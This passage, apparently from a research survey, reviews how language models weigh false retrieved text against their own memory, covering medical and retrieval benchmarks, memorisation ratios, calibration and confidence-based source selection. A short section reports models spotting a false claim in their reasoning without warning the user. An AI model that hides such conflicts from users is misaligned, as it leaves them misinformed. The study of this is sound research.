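The newest models have more knowledge than GPT-4o, and many can reason at length before they answer. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on medical exam questions, first with each question alone and then with one false claim supporting a wrong option. Average accuracy across 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting fell from 71.1% to 38.0%.

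GPT-5.4, at a medium reasoning setting, lost 36.1% of its correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a high setting, started with slightly more correct answers (83.5% against 81.3%) but lost 65.0% of them. More reasoning helped only in some cases. A panel of clinicians and medical researchers checked a sample of the questions and judged the original answer still correct after the false claim in only 84.3% of the reviews, so some of the lost answers may not be real mistakes.

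The table compares these results with older ones. It shows the share of answers that a model got right without supplied text but not with false text.

| Source | Model | Reasoning | Known answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o | None | 67.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | Claude Opus, 2024 version | None | 41.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Six open-weight models | Off | At least 75.4% |
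| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Medium | 36.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 65.0% |

The table shows that false text still makes good recent models lose many correct answers, and that results can differ greatly between models tested on the same questions. It can't show whether models have improved since 2024, because the questions and the false texts differ between sources.

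These results don't give an SF for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Zhou and colleagues never supplied a true claim alone. Yang, Ma and Du (2026) did use matched texts in *RAGStress*. They had a model turn multiple-choice exam questions into short articles that state the right answer, and then write faulty versions of each article. They tested five models, including one from 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6), on 700 questions. When an article asserted a wrong answer, models missed 25% to 72% of the questions they had answered correctly with the clean version.

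Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.3% without articles, 98.6% with clean ones and 27% with factually corrupted ones. The last score is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its SF would be about 63%, so an even mix of clean and corrupted articles would raise its accuracy by about 20 points. Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy without retrieval didn't predict how well a model withstood corrupted articles, which is consistent with the contrast between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

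No published test seems to have given 2026 models the same questions with both true and false text, and with reasoning both on and off. None of these results include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which Wang and colleagues used to screen their questions.

Luo and colleagues put false documents into more realistic requests, such as one to update an emergency department's protocol for chest wounds. One document recommended draining the space around the lung for a patient whose symptoms pointed to blood around the heart. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, much as the models in ClashEval rejected absurd values and accepted small errors.

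In the multiple-choice tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. A model can therefore identify a false claim in its reasoning without warning the user, and a test that checks only final answers would miss this.

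Reasoning can also make a model too likely to discount a source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Sonnet had to report what a source claimed. When the claim conflicted with the model's beliefs, it reported the claim faithfully 66.7% of the time when answering directly, but 10.3% when reasoning first. It often treated the source as a parody or a thought experiment. Even when the claims were correct, it reported only 42.4% of them faithfully after reasoning, apparently because some were counterintuitive. These figures don't measure $\text{Acc}_t$, because the task was to report a claim rather than answer a factual question, but they are a good reason to check $\text{Acc}_t$ whenever reasoning appears to make a model more resistant to false text.

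## What makes a model follow the text or its memory

Whether a model keeps its own answer or follows a false text can depend on how the text reads, how well the model knows the fact, how many passages agree and the instructions in the prompt. Differences in these conditions between experiments explain much of an old disagreement about whether models rely too much on their memory or on the supplied text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a May 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, illustrates the disagreement by contrasting the 2021 experiments of Longpre and colleagues, in which models kept their own answer in about 47% of cases, with the 2023 experiments of Xie and colleagues, in which models followed the text in about 96% of cases.

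### Checking the 47% and the 96%

Both of the older papers measure stubbornness with the memorisation ratio. Let $p_o$ be the share of questions on which the model gives its original answer despite the altered text, and $p_s$ the share on which it gives the text's substitute. Then

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

The ratio ignores every other response, such as a third answer or "uncertain".

The 47% does not appear in the text or tables of Longpre and colleagues. The nearest figure there, 47.5%, is the share of made-up answers in a sample of 40 responses that matched neither the original nor the substitute. For a T5 model trained on Natural Questions, the memorisation ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had come up in training, 9.3% on news questions and 1.5% on new questions with new answers. Longpre and colleagues kept every question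 that the model had answered correctly when given the original passage, so it may not have been able to answer many of them without the passage. The low ratios therefore don't necessarily show that the model followed the text over a memorised answer.

The 96% follow rate attributed to Xie and colleagues is probably 100% minus ChatGPT's memorisation ratio of 3.7% on PopQA. They don't report the 96% figure themselves, and the ratio comes from a test with two false passages, not one. Across the eight models in that test, the equivalent figure ranges from 84% to 98% on PopQA and from 55% to 97% on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that need several steps of reasoning.

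So the 49-point gap is between numbers that aren't comparable. But the underlying difference is real, since Xie and colleagues reproduced it within a single study.

### Swapped names and fluent passages

In one study, each model first answered a question from memory and wrote a paragraph of supporting background. It was then shown text that contradicted its answer, produced in two ways. The older method replaced the name in the model's own paragraph, which produced text like "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". The other used ChatGPT to write a new passage supporting the wrong answer. The models mostly kept their own answers when they saw swapped names, even though they were told to use the text, and mostly gave them up when they saw the new passages. Larger models resisted the swapped names more than smaller ones from the same family, perhaps because they are better at noticing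 factual errors like the one about the Washington Monument.

The models were the same, so the text must account for the change, but coherence may not be the whole reason. One of the new passages claims that Néma is the capital of France, cites the French government's website and adds a royal palace, museums and galleries. This is more coherent than a paragraph about Paris with one word changed, but it also contains far more invented support for the wrong answer.

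*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* suggests that a false text doesn't need the extra support if nothing in it clashes with the false claim. Recent models nearly always accepted a single bare sentence that named, say, the wrong director of a film. A sentence this short has no leftover details to contradict the false name. Such details probably protected the models from swapped names.

Models can also fall back on memory when the text makes no sense. Longpre and colleagues replaced some answers with names of the wrong type, such as putting the United Nations in place of Saint Peter at the gates of heaven. When they put a word where a number or date should be, the memorisation ratio was at least 83% on questions resembling the training data. It stayed low on questions with new answers, which makes sense because a model can't fall back on an answer it never learned.

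In real search results, other features of the text seem to matter more. Augenstein reports that models made more use of passages that closely resembled the question and of passages from fact-checking sites, which tend to be assertive and to the point. The models were less faithful to long passages. Her group also found that models reject supplied text less often than synthetic tests suggest, and that no single feature predicted when a model would fail to use it.

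Even irrelevant text can stop a model from using its memory. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one irrelevant passage with each of a set of questions it could answer consistently. ChatGPT chose the answer from its memory only 9.8% of the time and "uncertain" 72.0% of the time. Llama 2 7B did worse, choosing an answer from the irrelevant passage in 92.4% of cases. Choosing "uncertain" is defensible when the task is to answer from the evidence, but it also means that a bad search can prevent a user from getting an answer the model could have given from memory.

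### The Three Regimes framework

Jeripity Venkata argues that studies disagree because they put models in three different situations, which he calls regimes:

- The model sees a document and a question, and nothing in the prompt brings up its own answer. Here the quality of the document should decide the outcome, and it should matter little how well the model knows the fact.
- The prompt contains both the document and the model's own answer, for example because the model gave that answer earlier in the conversation. Now the model should resist more when it knows the fact well.
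- The prompt tells the model which source to use. This instruction should outweigh everything else.

He tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. He divided the questions into three equal groups by Wikipedia page views for the question's subject, as a proxy for how often the fact appeared in training. The false text was always a single sentence. In the competitive condition, the model first answered the question and then, in the next turn, was given the false sentence and the question again. For the last condition, he used 100 questions and told the models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge.

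The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. "Obscure" is the group with the fewest page views, and "famous" is the group with the most.

| Model | Sentence alone: obscure | Famous | After answering first: obscure | Famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
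| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

When told to use only the document, all five models adopted the false answer every time. The instruction therefore changed the behaviour of Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost completely. Committing to an answer hardly helped Gemini, yet it could resist the false sentence when asked to, so it seems to defer to the text by default and not because it is unable to resist.

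The claim that the instruction is the strongest factor holds for only some models. DeepSeek, for example, adopted the false answer more often when told to use its own knowledge (70.8%) than when it had simply answered the question first (53.4% over all groups). Hedging explains part of that difference, since a quarter of its responses after answering first gave neither answer.

### Where the framework is weak

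The prediction about lone documents has the least support. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that he never varied the quality of the text, so the prediction rests on the comparison between Longpre and Xie.

His prompts also changed more than one thing at a time. In a milder version of the competitive condition, he reminded the model of its answer ("You said...") in the same message as the false sentence. GPT-5.5 then adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time, compared with 84.0% when it had actually answered in an earlier turn. He attributes the drop to the structure of the conversation. But the two-turn prompt, unlike the reminder, also told the model that a new source disagreed, and that alone could make a model more cautious. Similarly, the prompt that told the model to use its own knowledge also warned that the document might contain errors.

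A deeper problem is that the framework can be adjusted to fit results that contradict it. When the reminder failed to make Claude and GPT-5.5 more resistant on famous facts, the paper suggested that such prompts may belong to the lone-document regime. When Llama resisted famous falsehoods in the lone-document condition, the paper attributed most of this to a memory strong enough to compete with the text without prompting. (Some of the false sentences were also absurd, such as one that made an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE the father of the American senator Rand Paul.) Both explanations may be right, but the regime can't predict how a model will respond if the response is used to decide which regime applies.

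The paper also contains an error that overstates the danger. It reports that GPT-5.5, after answering first, followed the false text in 94.6% of cases "even for high-certainty items", but its own table gives 71.0% for the famous facts and 94.6% for the obscure ones.

Despite these reservations, the three situations are a useful checklist for reading other studies, because a follow rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model had already committed to an answer and what the prompt told it to do.

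### How common the fact is

Models are less likely to follow false text about famous facts than about obscure ones, but mostly when something else in the prompt supports their own answer. When they had answered before seeing the false text, Claude, GPT-5.5, Llama and DeepSeek all abandoned obscure facts 21 to 31 percentage points more often than famous ones. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023. When GPT-4 was given one passage supporting its answer and one contradicting it, it kept its answer about 80% of the time on the most popular questions, well above its average.

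Without such support, even a firm memory does little to stop a model from following false text. Xie and colleagues discarded questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background paragraph, which happened between 2% and 17% of the time on PopQA. The models presumably held the remaining answers firmly, yet they still abandoned most of them after reading a fluent false passage. ClashEval similarly found that models follow the text only somewhat less often when they are confident in their own answers.

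Page views are a rough proxy, and they may partly reflect whether the model knew the answer at all. The five models in the *Three Regimes* tests answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly with no document, so many of the "own answers" they abandoned were wrong guesses. When reminded of its own answer, Llama switched to the document's false answer in 83.0% of cases where its own had been wrong and 56.6% where it had been right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

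### Facts that change

A model can be unsure of a fact that appears often in its training text if that text gives different answers. For instance, articles from different years name different prime ministers. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied whether such inconsistency affects how a model treats supplied text. They collected 5,689 questions, each with two competing answers. About 2,500 concern static facts, which nobody had edited in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Another 2,495 concern facts edited more than once, and 694 come from controversial Wikipedia articles on which editors kept reversing each other's changes. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2-7B.

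To measure how consistently a model holds a fact, they used *semantic entropy*. The model answers the same question several times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning, so that "Chicago" and "the city of Chicago" count as one. With $V$ groups $g_1, \dots, g_V$ and a question $x$,

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \log p(g_v \mid x).$$

A model that always means Chicago scores 0. One that splits evenly between Chicago and Philadelphia scores $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

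A second measure, the coherent persuasion score, captures how far a text moves the model. The researchers sample answers with and without the text, group both sets by meaning, and average the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are) over all pairs of groups:

$$CP(c) = \frac{1}{R\,U}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{u=1}^{U} \mathrm{KL}(p_r, p_u),$$

where the $R$ groups come from answers without the text and the $U$ groups from answers with it.

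Marjanović and colleagues found that altered text swayed models most on static facts and least on facts that change or that people dispute. This is a problem for retrieval, because changeable facts are the ones that most need updating. How often a fact changes predicted the effect better than its popularity did. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports the correlations as 0.27 and 0.10 in absolute value. The correlation for semantic entropy, which measures the spread of a model's own answers, was practically zero, so it did not help identify which answers a text could change.

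A correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation, and the design of the persuasion score may partly explain why. The score measures how much the text shifts the model's answer, not which answer the model ends up giving. A model that strongly favors Chicago needs a large shift to answer Philadelphia, while a model that is already split between the two needs a smaller one. A low score on a changeable fact could therefore mean that the model had no strong favorite before it read the text.

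Jeripity Venkata looked for the same effect in his PopQA questions and found none. Edit counts were unrelated to page views, and only page views predicted resistance. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because he counted edits to the whole entry, whereas DynamicQA counted edits to the particular fact. People may edit a film's entry often even though the film's director doesn't change.

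### How many passages agree

Models tend to follow the majority of the passages they are given, but they give extra weight to passages that agree with their memory. Xie and colleagues varied the mix of agreeing and conflicting passages on PopQA and measured how often a model kept its original answer, excluding cases where it chose "uncertain".

| Passages supporting the model's own answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
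|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 of 2 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 of 4 | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| 2 of 2 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

GPT-4 kept its answer half the time even when passages contradicting it outnumbered supporting ones two to one. Both models also kept their own answer more often with two passages on each side than with one. Xie and colleagues interpret this as a confirmation bias that grows with the amount of supporting text. On StrategyQA, however, the extra passages made almost no difference to either model (50.0% and 48.9% for ChatGPT, 72.8% and 72.9% for GPT-4). Some of the added passages were human-written, so they may also have differed in quality.

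Memory seems to play almost no part when a model is given dozens of passages. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2022 study by Hung-Ting Chen, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi in which models given 50 to 100 passages returned to a memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time. But according to *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024), when the same researchers altered some passages so that they no longer supported an answer, the change had little effect, and the models still gave an answer that the passages mentioned.

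### Where the question goes

Changing where the question appears relative to the document can make a model less likely to follow false text. In a small experiment with false contexts, Huang and colleagues measured GPT-4o mini's accuracy with the question placed either after the document or before it.

| Test set | Document first | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.3% | 48.0% |
| PopQA | 33.1% | 48.3% |
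| RedditQA | 46.0% | 78.8% |

The prompts in this experiment probably also warned the model that the document might be wrong. The question-first scores nearly match those of the warning prompt in the main results (48.0%, 48.3% and 79.0%), and the document-first scores are far above the 11% to 13% that the model achieved on these sets with plain prompting. If the prompts did include a warning, the order accounts for 40% to 50% of the improvement over plain prompting, and the warning accounts for the rest. The order might matter less, or not at all, without a warning.

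Huang and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with true contexts, so it is uncertain how much the change lowers accuracy there, though the drop is probably small. Given true contexts, the full prompt, with the warning and the question first, lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on RedditQA and by less than one point on PopQA, and raised it slightly on TriviaQA.

We can only guess why order matters. A model of this kind processes its input from left to right, so when the question comes first, the model may have begun to recall an answer before it reaches the false claim. The order of two conflicting passages also affects which one a model follows, but not always in the same direction. When Xie and colleagues varied the order on PopQA, ChatGPT favoured the first passage and Llama 2 7B favoured the last.

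### What training does

Models learn how much to rely on supplied text from their training examples. Longpre and colleagues showed this by varying the passages that T5 saw in training. When a passage doesn't contain the answer, the model can reduce its error only by memorising the answer, so it learns to rely less on passages. The worse the training passages were, the more often the model later ignored an altered passage. Training only on passages that contained the answer almost eliminated the problem. The problem was worse in larger models. On questions from the training set, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

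They then added passages with swapped names to the training data and trained the model to give the swapped answer. The memorisation ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy with unaltered passages rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on new questions with new answers, and from 21.4% to 25.8% on news questions, but fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions. The model had become better at using the passage and relied less on what it had memorised. It had also learned to repeat false text, which the researchers intended, but a situatedly faithful model would not follow the text when it is wrong.

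Something similar can happen in instruction tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on examples of requests and good responses. The best-known study of this is *Context-Parametric Inversion* by Goyal and colleagues (2024). *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) summarises it as tracing the problem to examples that include a text but whose answers are already in the model's memory. If a training example pairs an accurate page about Daley with the answer "Chicago", training rewards the model equally for reading the answer and for remembering it. Many such examples strengthen the model's memory and teach it to rely less on the page. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* remedies this by adding counterfactual examples, in which memory gives the wrong answer and the model has to read the text to get the right one.

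Another cause may be that few examples in instruction data require the model to use text supplied by the user. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found this in three common datasets and suggests that models learn from it to give the user's text less weight. During training, the researchers added a special indicator to the examples that did depend on such text. The trained models made better use of the text when the prompt included the indicator. An operator can leave the indicator out, so this method is more flexible than making a model favour the supplied text in every case.

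Training only on text-dependent examples can make a model worse at following instructions. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), this training made Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, more faithful to its text but cut its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. The trained model also wrote much shorter answers, which probably explains part of the drop. Among answers of similar length before and after training, the scores fell by 22.0%.

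These results help explain how T5 in 2021 and ChatGPT in 2023 could behave so differently. T5 had trained on thousands of questions, often paired with passages that lacked the answer, from the same collection that researchers then used to test it. The later chat models had trained to follow instructions, and the instruction in these tests was to use the text.

### Inside the model

Researchers have also looked for the components that determine whether a model follows the text or its memory. Much of this work concerns attention heads, which move information from one position in the input to another. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues that identified some heads that mainly help the model recall facts and others that mainly carry information over from the supplied text, though a single head can do some of both. *ReDeEP*, a 2025 study,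 traced made-up answers to two faults that can occur together: heads that should copy from the text fail to retain its information, and feed-forward layers add too much from memory.

If feed-forward layers supply the remembered answer, silencing them should make a model follow the supplied text. ParamMute silenced them and added some training, and the model then followed counterfactual text far more often. This is good evidence that the layers influence whether a model follows the text or its memory, but not that they store the facts. Augenstein reports that her group could remove most of the neurons in the feed-forward layers they examined without much effect on the models' predictions. She suggests that attention may hold more of the knowledge than researchers had assumed.

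Changing a model's internals hasn't proved reliably better than simpler methods. Augenstein's group compared a wide range of techniques for managing conflicts between text and memory, from plain prompts to changes inside the network, and found that none was best overall. Larger models used the supplied text better on average, but a small model could outperform them with the technique that suited it best.

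## Choosing between memory and text by comparing confidence

A system can decide question by question whether to trust the model's memory or the supplied text, whereas training a model to follow the text, or suppressing its memory, favors the text on every question. The model answers once from memory and once from the text. If the answers differ, the system estimates how reliable each one is and picks the one more likely to be right.

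### The ideal choice

Suppose that the model's memory is right about a question with probability $q$ (which earlier stood for the question itself) and that the text is right with probability $r$. Suppose also that the two are independent, meaning that whether one is right has no bearing on whether the other is. If the answers differ, then either only memory is right, with probability $q(1-r)$, or only the text is right, with probability $r(1-q)$, or both are wrong. The last possibility doesn't favour either source, so the odds of memory against text are

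$$q(1-r) \;:\; r(1-q).$$

The term $qr$ appears on both sides and cancels, so memory is the better bet only if $q > r$.

Suppose a model's memory that Daley was mayor of Chicago has an 80% chance of being right. If half of all documents are false, then $r = 0.5$ and the odds are 0.4 to 0.1, or 4 to 1, in favor of memory. If 95% of documents are true, the odds are 0.04 to 0.19, so the text is almost five times as likely to be right. The model should keep its answer in the first case and give it up in the second, even though it is equally sure of its memory in both.

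If the only information about a document is how often such documents are true, the model should therefore keep its internal answer only when its confidence in that answer exceeds that rate. Huang and colleagues paired every question with one true and one false context, so a threshold of 0.5 suits their test. For a company whose files are 95% accurate, the threshold should be 0.95.

If $q$ and $r$ were the same for every question, this rule would always pick the same source, so it would do no better than always following or always ignoring the text. A confidence rule can beat those policies only if reliability varies between questions and the system can detect the variation.

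In practice, errors in memory and errors in the text are often not independent. Models learn from web pages, which repeat common misconceptions, so a model is more likely to be wrong when the page it is given is wrong too. Even then, the chance that only memory is right is $q$ minus the chance that both are right, and the chance that only the text is right is $r$ minus that same chance, so memory is still the better choice exactly when $q > r$.

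Agreement between memory and text is weaker evidence of a correct answer when the two share misconceptions. Let $q = 0.8$ and $r = 0.5$ again, but suppose that whenever memory is wrong, the text contains the same misconception. Memory and text then agree on 70% of questions, with both right on 50% and both wrong on 20%. A rule that acts only on disagreements can't catch these errors. Shared misconceptions also distort the estimate of $q$, because a model that has read a false claim many times will probably be confident in it.

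### Calibration and discrimination

In practice $q$ is unknown, so the system has to use the model's confidence instead. That confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways.

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$, a share $p$ of the answers it gives with that confidence are right:

$$\Pr(y(a) = 1 \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

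The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 100%, and assigning confidence at random gives 50%.

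Huang and colleagues show with an example that calibration isn't enough for choosing between sources. A model that knows the answer to half the questions and reports 50% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but any confidence threshold would either keep all its answers or replace them all with the text's. If half the texts are false, either policy gets 50% of the questions right, while perfect judgement about which source to trust would get 75%.

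Poor calibration is much less serious than poor discrimination, which no confidence threshold can make up for. An operator can correct poor calibration by moving the threshold. For example, a model that reported 60% confidence for every right answer and 59% for every wrong one would be badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two numbers would sort its answers perfectly.

### Six rules and their scores

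Huang and colleagues tested several rules for making the choice. Each one starts by having the model write an internal answer without the text and, separately, a context answer that agrees with the text even if the text is wrong. A fixed rule then selects one of the two:

- With a threshold on internal confidence, the system keeps the internal answer if the model's confidence in it exceeds 0.5, and otherwise uses the context answer. Confidence here is the probability the model gave to the words of its answer.
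- With a threshold on context confidence, the system uses the context answer if the model gave it a probability above 0.5, and otherwise falls back on the internal answer.
- With self-evaluation of the internal answer, a further prompt asks the model whether its own answer is correct. If it replies that it is, the system keeps the answer.
- With self-evaluation of the context, the prompt asks whether the document is correct, and the system uses the context answer if the model replies that it is.
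- With raw token probabilities, the system computes the average probability of the tokens (words or parts of words) in each answer and picks the answer with the higher average.
- With percentiles, the system compares ranks instead. It checks how each answer's average probability ranks among answers of the same kind on a separate set of questions, and picks the answer with the higher rank.

The two token-probability rules come from Wu and colleagues. The table gives the situated faithfulness score (SF) for each rule, averaged over the six test sets.

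| Method | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 51.7% | 53.9% | 51.0% |
| Threshold on context confidence | 53.2% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| Token probabilities, raw | 58.4% | 73.0% | 53.5% |
| Token probabilities, by percentile | 61.1% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Self-evaluation of the context | 63.5% | 72.4% | 53.1% |
| Self-evaluation of the internal answer | 65.0% | 72.6% | 54.1% |
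| Threshold on internal confidence | 66.9% | 74.3% | 58.7% |
| Ignoring the text | 59.0% | 70.8% | 47.4% |

The threshold on internal confidence did best for all three models, while a similar threshold on context confidence helped two of them little or not at all. Most of the gap is explained by how well each confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUC. Across the three models and six test sets, AUC was between 67% and 87% for internal confidence and between 42% and 64% for context confidence.

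When a model answers from memory, a low probability often means that it has several candidate answers. When it copies an answer from a document, it gives the copied words a high probability because they are on the page, whether or not they are true. Wu and colleagues found that probabilities were spread almost evenly across the range for answers from memory but clustered near 1 for answers from text. With a threshold of 0.5, the context rule therefore nearly always picks the text. On RedditQA, GPT-4o mini answered 13.1% of questions correctly with false contexts under this rule, compared with 12.5% under plain prompting.

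### How much of the gain is judgement

Much of the rise from 51.7% to 66.9% comes from relying on memory where memory is good, rather than from better judgement. A fairer baseline uses one policy for each whole test set, either plain prompting or ignoring the text, whichever scores higher. That baseline would average 63.8% for GPT-4o mini, so the internal threshold adds about three points. It adds less than one point for GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B.

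The advantage also varies a lot between test sets. GPT-4o mini gained about ten points over the better fixed policy on PopQA, where it answered 56.7% of the questions correctly from memory. It gained almost nothing on RedditQA, where its accuracy from memory was already 80.7% and left little room to improve. On ClashEval, where its accuracy from memory was only 20.0%, the rule scored 42.6%, six points below plain prompting, because it kept many wrong answers in which the model had high confidence.

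Whether the internal threshold improves overall accuracy also depends on the share of contexts that are false. Averaged over the six test sets, it raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy with false contexts from 10.1% to about 52%, but lowered accuracy with true contexts from 93.3% to about 81%. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than about 22% of contexts are false, by the break-even formula used earlier for a warning prompt. If 5% are false, it cuts accuracy from about 89% to 80%.

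The simple model predicts this, since a threshold of 0.5 is far too low when most documents are true. A threshold near 0.95 would do less damage but would also preserve fewer correct answers from memory.

### Thresholds that do not transfer

Huang and colleagues varied the internal threshold for GPT-4o mini from 0 to 1 and found a different best value for each task, even though half the texts were false in every test set. Under the simple model, 0.5 should suit every task, but only if the language model is calibrated. A language model that is overconfident on obscure questions may report 80% confidence in answers that are right half the time, and the threshold for those questions should then be 0.8.

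Tuning the threshold on extra questions from the same test set raised Llama-3-8B's average slightly, from 58.7% to 60.6%. Measuring confidence differently made little difference once the threshold was tuned. In one variant, the researchers used self-consistency, which samples several answers and measures the share that agree. The score fell to 55.7% with the standard threshold but was 60.7% with a tuned one.

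Huang and colleagues also recalibrated Llama-3-8B's confidence using isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the accuracy observed at about that level while keeping the scores in order. Calibration error fell on all six test sets, but SF improved on only four. On TriviaQA, calibration error fell from 13.6% to 6.8%, while SF dropped from 73.8% to 71.7%. On RedditQA, calibration error fell from 18.4% to 11.0%, and SF slipped from 77.3% to 76.7%. Average SF rose to 60.8%, almost exactly what tuning the threshold had achieved.

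Recalibration couldn't do much more than that, because it barely changes the order of the scores and so has little effect on discrimination (AUC moved by at most 1.3 points). The drops on TriviaQA and RedditQA are also small and may be partly chance, since recalibration used at most 100 extra questions per test set. On ClashEval, recalibration raised SF by five points, but mostly because the system stopped relying on the model's memory. Its accuracies, 86.7% with true contexts and 12.7% with false ones, are close to those of plain prompting.

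Comparing percentiles introduces its own bias. On ClashEval, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose correctly 61.5% of the time without correction, 69.3% with raw probabilities and 75.4% with percentiles. With percentiles, it followed false text over a correct memory in about 21% of cases, down from 61%, and kept a wrong memory despite true text in about 17%, up from 4%. But in Huang and colleagues' tests, percentiles lowered GPT-4o's average from 73.0% to 67.3%.

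The difference probably comes from how reliable the model's memory was. Wu and colleagues scored only questions on which exactly one source was right and weighted the two sources equally, so it was reasonable to treat a top-ranked internal answer and a top-ranked context answer as equally reliable. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o's memory is right 90.7% of the time, and even its least confident answers may be safer than a typical document in a test where half the documents are false. Percentile ranking ignores this, because half of all internal answers fall below the median however accurate they are. GPT-4o's accuracy with false contexts on TriviaQA fell from 75.3% with raw probabilities to 48.7% with percentiles, about what one would expect if the rule chose the text in half of the disagreements.

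### Training a model to judge its own answers

A perfect self-evaluator would solve the problem by letting the system keep every correct answer from memory and use the text for everything else. Huang and colleagues tried to get closer to this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B (training it further) on its own answers, labelled right or wrong.

The fine-tuned model scored higher on five of the six test sets, but on RedditQA its SF fell from 75.6% to 51.7%. After training, it classified only 13% of its correct RedditQA answers as correct, down from 85%, and it rejected all of its wrong ones. The system therefore used the Reddit post almost every time, and its accuracy with false posts dropped from 66.5% to 13.1%. Huang and colleagues treat RedditQA as unfamiliar to the trained evaluator, though they also list it among the training tasks.

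The same bias helped on ClashEval, where SF rose from 35.0% to 50.0%. The trained model rejected nearly all its answers there, which was usually right because most of them were wrong. Huang and colleagues call this improvement unexpected because they report that the evaluator's accuracy on ClashEval fell to 21%. That figure looks like a mistake, since the evaluator caught 99% of the wrong answers and accepted 12% of the right ones. With about four-fifths of the answers wrong, its accuracy should be about 82%.

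On both test sets, the trained evaluator did little more than make the system follow the text. A system that always follows the text scores an SF near 50%, so the rise on ClashEval isn't evidence of better self-knowledge.

### Removing false sentences

A model that chooses between an answer from memory and an answer from the document can end up discarding a document that is mostly right. Yu and colleagues instead remove the parts that seem false and let the model answer from the rest. Their method relies on the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads.

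1. The researchers run true and false statements through the model and record the activations at each layer.
2. They train a simple classifier for each layer to separate true statements from false ones, and keep the five best classifiers.
3. When a new context arrives, these classifiers score every token or every sentence, and the system averages their scores.
4. The system masks anything that scores below a threshold, so the model can't draw on it while answering.

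They set the threshold at 0.5 on TruthfulQA, where half the information was true, and at 0.2 on ConflictQA, where four-fifths of it was true. This follows the logic of the simple model, in which a system should need stronger evidence to reject text from a more reliable collection.

With token masking on TruthfulQA, Llama 2-Chat kept 85.8% of the answers it knew when given false information, up from 13.7%. But when it didn't know the answer and the information was true, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 43.4%. Masking whole sentences on ConflictQA gave a better balance, raising resistance to false information from 12.2% to 58.7% while acceptance of true information fell from 97.4% to 83.9%. Overall accuracy on ConflictQA rose only from 79.9% to 81.2% because most of the information was true.

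Yu and colleagues also compared their filter with cruder ones on TruthfulQA. Llama 2-Chat scored 49.1% when given all the information and 56.8% when given none. It scored 62.5% with the token filter and would have scored 72.5% with a perfect one, so the token filter achieved just over a third of the possible improvement over discarding everything. When the researchers instead asked the model whether each piece of information was true, it rejected 684 of 817 pieces, although only about half were false. It then scored 56.4%, no better than if the pieces had been selected at random.

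Operators usually can't read the activations of proprietary models, so Huang and colleagues also had the model itself delete the sentences it classified as untrue. SF was 55.1% for GPT-4o, barely above plain prompting, and 46.4% for Llama-3-8B, nearly five points below it. GPT-4o mini averaged 49.4%, but this may be slightly off because the published figures for PopQA and ClashEval are identical. The trained classifiers evidently detect something that the model doesn't output when prompted. But they need labelled examples similar to the text they will judge, and removing a false sentence doesn't supply the true one.

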